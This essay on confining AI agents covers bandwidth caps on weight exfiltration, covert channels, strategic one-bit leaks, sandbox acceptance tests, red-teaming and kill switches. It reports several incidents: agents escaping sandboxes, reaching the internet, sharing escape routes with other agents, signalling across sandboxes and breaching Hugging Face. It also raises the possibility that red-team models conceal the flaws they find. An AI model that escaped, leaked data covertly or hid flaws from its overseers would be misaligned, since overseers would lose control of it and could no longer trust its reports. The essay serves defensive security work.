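When programs have to share a machine, the operator can divide some of its resources in advance. Gligor gives the example of memory. If programs take memory from a common pool and return it, they can signal each other through the pool. Giving each program a fixed share removes that channel, but one program may then run out of memory while another's share is idle.

Fixed message formats limit hidden content by leaving the sender fewer choices. Suppose an agent's hourly report consists of one of eight status codes and a whole-number score from 0 to 100. Each report can carry at most log₂(8 × 101), or about 9.7 bits, so a 256-bit key would take at least 27 reports. Software at the boundary should build a new report from the two values and discard the original, so that spacing or field order can't carry anything extra. With this format, the agent can't explain why a test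 failed or report a problem that the codes don't cover.

Fixed timing stops the sender from using the moment of sending as a signal. The boundary software could hold messages and release a batch of the same size every ten seconds, adding padding when there is too little to send. Without padding, the sender could leak one bit every ten seconds by choosing whether to send, enough to leak a 256-bit key in 43 minutes. Padding hides this choice from someone tapping an encrypted line, but the recipient can still tell padding from a real message. Each message waits five seconds on average, so an agent that makes 200 requests one after another loses about 17 minutes.

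Adding noise, for instance by delaying replies at random, slows timing channels but seldom closes them. In the example with ten signals per second, noise that corrupts 40% of the signals cuts the channel's capacity by 97%, but a 256-bit key can still leak in about 15 minutes. The delays also affect legitimate programs and may make performance tests useless.

A rate limit caps how much data can cross a boundary each second, so it limits hidden content however the sender encodes it. At 1 megabit per second, a link can carry about 31,000 tokens of text per second, enough for about 600 agents that each write 50 tokens per second. But a researcher who needs 10 gigabytes of logs has to wait 22 hours. The limit also has no effect on channels that bypass the boundary.

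### The SL5 draft's cap on outgoing data

Thiergart and colleagues use a rate limit as the final protection for the Weight Enclaves, the isolated areas that hold a company's most sensitive models. The draft requires hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if an undetected intruder controls the computers inside. For example, the only outgoing line could have a transmitter that cannot run faster than 1 Mbit/s. The cap applies only to outgoing data, so software and training data can still come in quickly.

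The time a transfer takes is its size divided by the rate. Two terabytes of weights is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which takes 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds at 1 Mbit/s.

| Cap | 2 terabytes of weights | A page of text (20,000 bits) | A 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 20 microseconds | A quarter of a microsecond |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 20 milliseconds | A quarter of a millisecond |
| 1 kbit/s | 500 years | 20 seconds | A quarter of a second |
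| 1 bit/s | 500,000 years | 5.6 hours | About 4 minutes |

As Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge, the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the enclave needs to send. If they aren't, the company needs other controls. The draft leaves each company to set its own cap based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. A cap of about 250 kbit/s would make stealing two terabytes take two years.

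It should probably choose a lower figure, because a thief may not need all two terabytes. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, and a copy with 4-bit numbers usually works nearly as well. Sending that copy at 1 Mbit/s would take 46 days.

The cap also has to apply to the combined traffic on all outgoing links. A thief with access to ten links, each capped at 1 Mbit/s, could send a tenth of the weights over each and finish in less than 19 days. Rinberg and colleagues describe an extreme case in which 10,000 compromised servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the model. With a separate 1 Mbit/s cap on each server, the whole leak would take 27 minutes.

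Staff have to control the encrypted drives used for larger transfers at least as carefully as the link, because a single two-terabyte drive per day carries as much data as a 185 Mbit/s line.

The cap makes some research slower or more awkward, and the draft suggests ways to send out less data. A company can put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, summarise results there, and remove a model's reasoning before sending its answer. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, removing the reasoning cuts the outgoing text by 95%, but people can then check the reasoning only inside the enclave. A model could also send out only the plan for an experiment and leave a less capable model to carry it out, though perhaps less well.

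### When the outputs are as large as the weights

A company that serves the public can't set such a low cap. Rinberg and colleagues consider a one-terabyte model on servers that send out about a terabyte of responses per day. A thief who could use all that traffic could steal the weights in about a day.

The researchers propose checking the responses instead. A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, using numbers that a program generates from a starting value called a seed. A trusted second server can process the same prompt with the same seed and compare the tokens. If someone has tampered with the first server's choices, some tokens won't match. Small rounding differences between machines also cause mismatches, so the check has to tolerate a few.

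In a test on a model with 30 billion parameters, this tolerance left room for less than 0.5% of the hidden content that would otherwise fit. The theft would then take more than 200 days instead of one. If the check worked equally well in an enclave with a 1 Mbit/s cap, stealing two terabytes would take about 100 years instead of 185 days. The second server can process a finished response all at once, which is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as writing it, so checking a response takes less computing time than generating it again. However, the second server needs its own copy of the weights, which the company must also protect.

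A patient thief may leak so little in each response that none looks suspicious. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, therefore combine evidence from many responses. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each response by

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the response contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The number q is a cautious estimate of how often honest responses contain one, and λ sets how much each response changes the score. With q = 0.1 and λ = 2, a suspicious response multiplies the score by 2.8 and a clean one by 0.8. If the server is honest, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. The monitor averages seven of these scores, each using a different definition of "suspicious", and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. Allowing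 for a possible error in q, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee holds only while the prompts and software resemble those the operator used to estimate q.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated attacks on four models. When the thief didn't know the seed, the monitor always caught the leak, typically after 6 to 14 responses. A thief who knew the seed could hide better by leaking more slowly. The monitor caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token from one model but missed 0.030 bits per token from another over 250 responses. At the second rate, leaking two terabytes would take more than 500 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or about 30 responses of average length. The researchers accept that their method can slow the theft of weights but doesn't stop small secrets from leaking.

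Both methods check whether the server ran the model correctly. They would miss a model that hides information in its own choice of words, because the trusted server would produce the same text.

### When one bit is enough

Caps and checks like these count bits regardless of their meaning. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that limiting leaked bits does not necessarily limit harm if the communicating parties can choose which bits to send.

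The argument starts with Lampson's customer, whose confidential data might leak to a program's owner through the bill. Suppose the customer can't recalculate the bill and can only check that it looks plausible. The customer can still put an upper limit on the leak, which is the number of bits that one bill can hide multiplied by the number of bills. An ordinary program has no reason to fill that small space with the most damaging fact in the data, but a capable AI agent might. The conclusion depends on four assumptions:

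- Some reliable capacity remains after the operator has restricted the channel.
- The sender can work out which facts would do the most harm, and the receiver can use them.
- Both sides know enough in common to give a signal the same meaning without discussing it.
- The data include a damaging fact short enough to fit in the channel.

The third assumption relies on what game theorists call Schelling points, choices so obvious that different parties settle on them without communicating. For example, two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the main clock.

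Suppose a company uses an AI agent to analyse a gigabyte of confidential files during takeover talks. A bidder has publicly offered €500 million and would pay €600 million if it had to. The files show that the board has privately decided to accept €500 million. Each evening, the agent may send the bidder's agent one of two messages, "documents ready" or "documents delayed".

At most one bit out of 8 billion can leak per day, but that bit could cost the company €100 million, as much as leaking all the files. One bit would cost only about a cent if the harm were spread evenly over the files. But both agents know which question matters most, and "ready" is an obvious way to say yes. If the agent uses that evening's message to reveal that the board will accept the current offer, the bidder has no reason to raise it.

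Noise wouldn't protect the company for long. If a gateway swapped the two messages at random 40% of the time and the agent repeated its answer for 25 days, the more frequent message would still have about an 85% chance of being the right one. Honest users would also get false information about the documents two days in five.

Schroeder de Witt concludes that a bandwidth limit supports a claim about harm only if the operator can also establish at least one of three facts: the sender isn't strategic, meaning that it doesn't choose what to leak based on the consequences; the two sides lack the common knowledge they need to agree on a signal; or the remaining capacity is less than the entropy of the most harmful fact. In the takeover example, if the board's decision is equally likely to be yes or no, its entropy is one bit, so the third condition would require the total leak over all the talks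 to be less than one bit. In practice, the agent couldn't send any message whose content depended on the files.

### What the argument means for bandwidth caps

The argument does little to weaken the SL5 cap for its main purpose. A thief needs most of a model's weights before they are of much use, even if the thief takes the most valuable bits first. Schroeder de Witt accepts that ordinary capacity limits often work when the harm is spread over many bits.

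The cap gives much less protection to the other things the SL5 draft covers, such as research ideas. A page describing a new training method would cross a 1 Mbit/s link in 20 milliseconds. The cap also doesn't make the permitted outputs harmless, since a rival could use them to train a similar model.

The reasoning is sound, but it shows only that a tiny leak can cause great harm, not how often one will. The note reports no experiments of its own, but it cites studies in which language models settled on the same conventions without discussing them, and preliminary work suggesting that success depends on shared files, repeated contact and common knowledge. An operator can restrict the files and the contact, but common knowledge is harder to restrict, especially between two copies of the same model.

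The gap between leakage and harm was also already known, as Schroeder de Witt acknowledges. Researchers in quantitative information flow, which measures leaks mathematically, weigh a leak by what an attacker gains from it. Their models usually specify in advance what the attacker values, but AI agents might decide this for themselves during a task.

Schroeder de Witt also claims that more capable AI systems will help hidden communication more than oversight, because overseers will mainly get better at monitoring and reducing capacity. This is less convincing, because overseers could also use more capable systems to work out which facts each agent needs and withhold the rest.

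Authentication can make oversight harder. An investigator may test for a hidden channel by posing as an agent's partner and waiting for a reply. If the agents authenticate their hidden messages, the investigator can't imitate either of them.

For short secrets, the operator therefore has to limit the harm directly. Keys can stay in a security chip, where no agent can read them, and they can expire quickly. If a 256-bit key is valid for an hour, a channel needs about 0.07 bits per second to leak all of it in that time, so a lower limit keeps the whole key from leaking before it expires. But at that rate, a yes-or-no answer leaks in about 14 seconds. The company in the takeover talks would do better to keep the board's decision from any agent that communicates with the bidder. It could also require the bidder to submit a final sealed offer before the agent opens the files, so that the bidder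 could no longer use a leaked answer.

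## Testing the restrictions and cutting the connection

An allowlist, a certificate check or a cap on outgoing data does nothing if a wrong setting has switched it off. In July 2026 Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, reported that a configuration mistake had connected one of its test environments to the public internet. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, according to OpenAI. Trying to open an outside website from the test environment before the exercises began would probably have exposed the mistake.

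### An acceptance test

An acceptance test is a fixed series of checks that a system has to pass before anyone uses it. The tester sends requests from inside the sandbox, with the same permissions as the agent, and watches for them outside, using a server the tester controls and a recorder on the line that leaves the site. An error message inside the sandbox doesn't prove that a request was blocked, because a firewall may let the request out and block only the reply. The tester should first contact the outside server from an ordinary computer. Otherwise, a failed request might only mean that the server was off.

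For the agent that writes a forecasting program under a five-line policy, the test could run in this order:

1. Send one request of each approved kind, such as downloading a package and reading a forecast. If these fail, later refusals mean little, because a machine with a broken network card would refuse everything too.
2. Send forbidden requests by every protocol the machine supports, including web requests, DNS lookups, email, remote logins and clock requests, over both the old and the new system of internet addresses. Include near misses, such as an approved host with a forbidden path.
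3. Repeat the forbidden requests from child processes, the programs that the agent's own commands start. One of them should keep running after the original command has finished. Then repeat the requests from each of the agent's other tools, which may not run in the same sandbox.
4. Break the controls one at a time. Stop the proxy, load an empty policy, load a policy with a typing error and restart the machine. Until someone repairs the control, all outbound traffic should stop, including approved requests.
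5. Present an expired certificate, a revoked one, a genuine one with the wrong name and a signed order that the agent has already carried out. The system should refuse all four.
6. Compare the attempts with the log. If the tester sent 240 forbidden requests, the log should contain 240 refusals, each with the time, the sandbox, the destination and the rule that applied.

If a request is missing from the proxy's log, the tester needs to find out why. The request may have failed before it reached the proxy, for instance because the sandbox has no network route, in which case the operating system should have logged the failure. It may also have left by an unknown path, so the tester needs the recorder on the outside line to check for it.

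If the test that breaks the controls succeeds, it stops everyone's work, so the tester has to schedule it. Afterwards the tester restores the settings, deletes the test credentials and sends the approved requests again. The operator can automate the first three steps, which take minutes, and repeat them after every change to the software or the network.

### What an outside assessor should ask for

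An assessor can learn little from a certificate of a passed test, because the operator chose the tests. The assessor should ask for the list of links, the configuration the machines have actually loaded, and the raw results, including failed tests and the repairs that followed. The assessor can check the proxy's log against traffic records from the site's outer boundary. The assessor also needs to know who can change the policy or edit the logs, and should be able to send requests the operator hasn't seen in advance.

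A monitor's coverage matters as much as its accuracy. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its internal agents. The researchers estimated that the system was set up to check only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from agents that used GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. If a monitor caught 99% of the bad actions in the traffic it examined, but examined only 75% of the traffic, it could miss about a quarter of all bad actions. The researchers also found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents, and a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions from the monitor. OpenAI was expanding the system during the visit, so the figures describe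 an earlier version.

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, and worked on OpenAI's devices at its premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI has since told them that it patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this. An assessor should therefore ask at the start for the right to retest repairs and to state publicly that a summary leaves something out.

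### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the tester sends 300 forbidden requests and none gets through. If each had the same independent probability p of getting through, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

After about 300 trials with no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The upper limit after n trials with no failures is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show a rate below 0.1%.

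A 1% chance of each forbidden request getting through would be too high for an agent that keeps trying. If the agent made ten such requests in a run, about the average that Davidovich and colleagues found in runs with any refusals, it would have roughly a one in ten chance of getting at least one out.

The calculation also requires independent trials. Sending the same request 300 times mostly tests one rule once, so the tester should vary the protocol, destination, program and machine.

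Even a well-designed sample of tests gives little evidence of how the restrictions will hold up against an adversary that searches for weaknesses. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to write a request and the proxy wrongly allows one of them. A tester who tries 300 at random has a 97% chance of missing it. An agent that tries all 10,000 will find it, and can then use it every time and share it with other agents. According to OpenAI, agents at the company that had found ways to reach the internet shared them with other agents before the July break-in. Weaknesses can also combine. In 2025, OpenAI described flaws that seemed impossible to exploit until testers put them together.

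The 1% limit is therefore a reasonable estimate for software that contacts a forbidden site by accident. To learn how well the restrictions work against software that is trying to get out, the operator has to have someone deliberately try to get past them.

### OpenAI's red-team campaign

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. After OpenAI paused its most advanced training in September 2026, it gave this job to teams of AI agents. They ran on some of its most capable models, including the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber and an internal model. Tom's Hardware reports that the agents worked in parallel, trying to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary and communicate between isolated sandboxes.

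OpenAI gave the agents source code, configuration details and documents describing potential vulnerabilities. The agents attacked purpose-built copies of the research infrastructure, using hundreds of billions of tokens. In some extra tests, OpenAI assumed that the inner protections had already failed and started an agent outside its sandbox, beyond the reach of the monitors and in full control of its host machine.

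The weaknesses fell into three broad classes. Some were previously unknown flaws in open-source software, including the virtual machines that isolate the agents. Others were configuration mistakes in services that OpenAI runs. The agents also communicated between sandboxes over covert channels, using processors, storage and a store of TLS certificates that the sandboxes shared.

The agents discovered more for themselves in some classes than in others. In most tests of communication between sandboxes, OpenAI pointed the agents towards a channel or gave them a protocol for using it. Those results mainly show that agents can operate such a channel when asked, and are much weaker evidence that they would find one alone. The agents must have found the previously unknown software flaws themselves, although the documents they received may have narrowed the search.

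The generous conditions were sensible because a defence that works only while the attacker doesn't know its design may fail after one leaked document, and an agent working inside a company may be able to read the documents anyway. But results obtained under these conditions don't measure how often ordinary models would escape.

Besides repairing its software and network, OpenAI added monitoring checks to spot models trying to work together, according to Engadget. One of the software flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had corrected the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it created a security problem, but had not released a new version at the time. An operator therefore has to check which version each machine runs as well as whether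 a correction exists.

OpenAI concluded that the agents had found no easy way onto the internet that they could also hide from its monitors, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That conclusion leaves room for routes that take a lot of work and for easy routes that set off an alarm, so the containment still depends partly on monitors and on people who respond to them. Attacks on a copy may also miss a setting that someone later changes by mistake on the real system, so the acceptance test has to run on the real system.

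### Continuous red-teaming and safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are harder to make rigorous for AI because each new level of capability adds complexity. In an October statement published in ETV Bharat, OpenAI said that large-scale red-teaming would be part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training and evaluation can proceed, and that it had reserved substantial computing power to keep attacking its own environment.

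For a research cluster, the main claim might be that no job can send more than one gigabyte to the internet before staff stop it. The operator would need evidence for several smaller claims. Inspections and traffic records support the claim that the list of links is complete. The acceptance test shows that each link blocks what it should. The red team's report shows what attackers with stated skills and resources failed to do after the latest repairs. Measured response times and the speed of the outgoing line show how much data could leave before staff respond if these checks missed something.

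Test results go out of date. A red team that failed in October tested the configuration in use then, with the models available then, and OpenAI expects future models to find vulnerabilities that nobody knows about yet. Continuous red-teaming keeps this part of the safety case current. The operator should decide in advance which events suspend approval, such as a new model that outperforms the attackers or a new outside connection.

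Using the company's own models as attackers makes testing on this scale affordable, but a model that pursued its own aims might find a flaw and not report it. To check for this, the operator can plant known flaws in the copy and count how many the agents report. If they report 18 of 20, a human team can look into the two they didn't report. This wouldn't catch a model that recognised the planted flaws and reported only those. The company also has a commercial interest in approving its own safety case, which is a good reason to have outsiders examine it.

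### How to cut a connection

If a monitor reports that a job is sending data to an unknown server, the operator can intervene in four ways, each of which leaves something running.

| Action | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | New logins | Open connections, and services that need no login |
| Close existing sessions | Open connections | New connections using other credentials |
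| Block at the perimeter | Traffic across the site's outer boundary | Activity inside, and links that bypass the boundary |
| Stop the job | The model's output and the job's programs | Programs that the job started on other machines |

In a planned shutdown, staff should revoke credentials before closing sessions, or a program may reconnect at once. If data is already leaving, they should first block traffic at the network perimeter, because they can do that without knowing which credentials or programs are involved. None of these steps stops someone from using a copied API key elsewhere, so staff also have to cancel the key at the service that accepts it. They should pause the sandbox instead of deleting it, because investigators will need its memory and files.

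A partial shutdown can create false confidence. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI's security team opened an incident after agents' activity had crashed an internal software service. The team blocked a known way of gaining extra permissions, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service. These steps dealt with the weaknesses staff knew about but did not establish that the agents had no others. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

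Stopping a job is difficult in a large research organisation because researchers constantly change the code that runs their experiments. In November, OpenAI introduced a central system that doesn't rely on this code. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job gets an identification number, which it must send with every request for a model's output. Before producing output, the software that runs the model checks with the central system that the job still has permission. Once a person or a monitor has ordered the job to stop, the central system refuses permission. The software stores each permission for a short time because checking every request would create too much traffic, so a stopped job may keep getting output for up to 35 seconds.

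The halt stops only the model's output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the rest of the job may keep running. If the model has already started a program that copies files to an outside server, that program could keep copying without the model. Staff therefore still have to end the job's programs and block the connection.

### Alert times and halt times

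The 35 seconds start when the system receives the order to stop, so they don't include the time to notice a problem or decide what to do. In August, OpenAI set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

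A 1 Gbit/s link carries 125 megabytes per second. The table shows how much data could leave during each interval over such a link and over one capped at 1 Mbit/s.

| Interval | Length | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to halt | 35 seconds | 4.4 GB | 4.4 MB |
| Target for the alert | 30 minutes | 225 GB | 225 MB |
| Alert, review and halt | 60 minutes 35 seconds | 454 GB | 454 MB |
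| Delay before the manual stop in September | About 2.5 hours | 1,125 GB | 1.1 GB |

The halt takes up about 1% of the full hour. OpenAI is working to reduce it to zero, but shortening the alert and the review would save far more time. If a safety case allows a loss of one gigabyte, the faster link would reach that limit in eight seconds, while the slower link would take more than two hours. This difference is a strong argument for the physical cap that Thiergart and colleagues propose, which works even if every alarm fails.

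The September incident shows how a shutdown can be delayed. The monitor flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The 1,125 gigabytes in the table is what a fast link could have carried in that time, not an estimate of what the model sent.

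Staff can also make the wrong decision when they aren't confused. Weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, on-call staff decided that an evaluation didn't need to be stopped, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but the developers already knew about the incident when they expanded the system, so a new kind of attack would be a harder test. An early alert would also help only if someone acted on it.

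For the most serious alerts, the operator should set the monitor to pause the job immediately by default, and staff could resume it after a review. If only one pause in 50 were justified, the other 49 would waste some computing time, but most jobs can continue from a saved copy. For less serious alerts, the monitor can wait for a person to respond and pause the job automatically if nobody does within five minutes.

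### Protecting the shut-off

The shut-off is itself a channel that an attacker could misuse. An attacker who can forge orders can halt the company's work or restart a job that staff have stopped, and one who can block orders can keep a job running.

To prevent forgery, the system that carries out the orders should accept them only from approved people and monitors, each with their own signing key. No agent should have access to these keys. Every order needs the job's number and a counter, so that an intruder can't restart a job by reusing an old order to resume it. Resuming a job should take two signatures, like any order that widens an agent's permissions. The job's number also has to be tied to a credential that other jobs can't use, or a stopped job could continue under another job's number. Many clusters restart failed jobs automatically, so the operator should make sure a stopped job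 can't get a new number without approval.

Blocking is harder to prevent, but the operator can make it useless. According to *Control Room*, OpenAI's account of the system, model output stops if the system goes down. An intruder who cut the system off would therefore stop the models instead of freeing them, as with a cluster that needs regular signed permission to run. In November this rule applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The company also keeps checking for models that run outside the system, where no order would reach them.

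The drawback is that a fault or a flood of false requests can stop all research at once. Running several copies of the permission system on separate machines reduces this risk, but every copy must receive stop orders promptly, or a stopped job could get permission from a copy that hasn't received the order. The route for stop orders shouldn't depend on the proxy, DNS server or login service that staff may be about to shut down. A perimeter block could also cut off an administrator working from home, so someone on site needs a switch to disconnect the outside line by hand.

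According to CIOL, OpenAI has not disclosed independent measurements of the 35-second limit, how often it has used the system, or how many halts were false alarms. An operator can measure how long a halt takes by running a drill. Staff start a harmless job that sends a steady stream of test data to a server they control, order the job to stop, and measure the time from the order until the last data crosses the perimeter. They should repeat the drill at night, with the usual administrator absent and the main route for stop orders disconnected.
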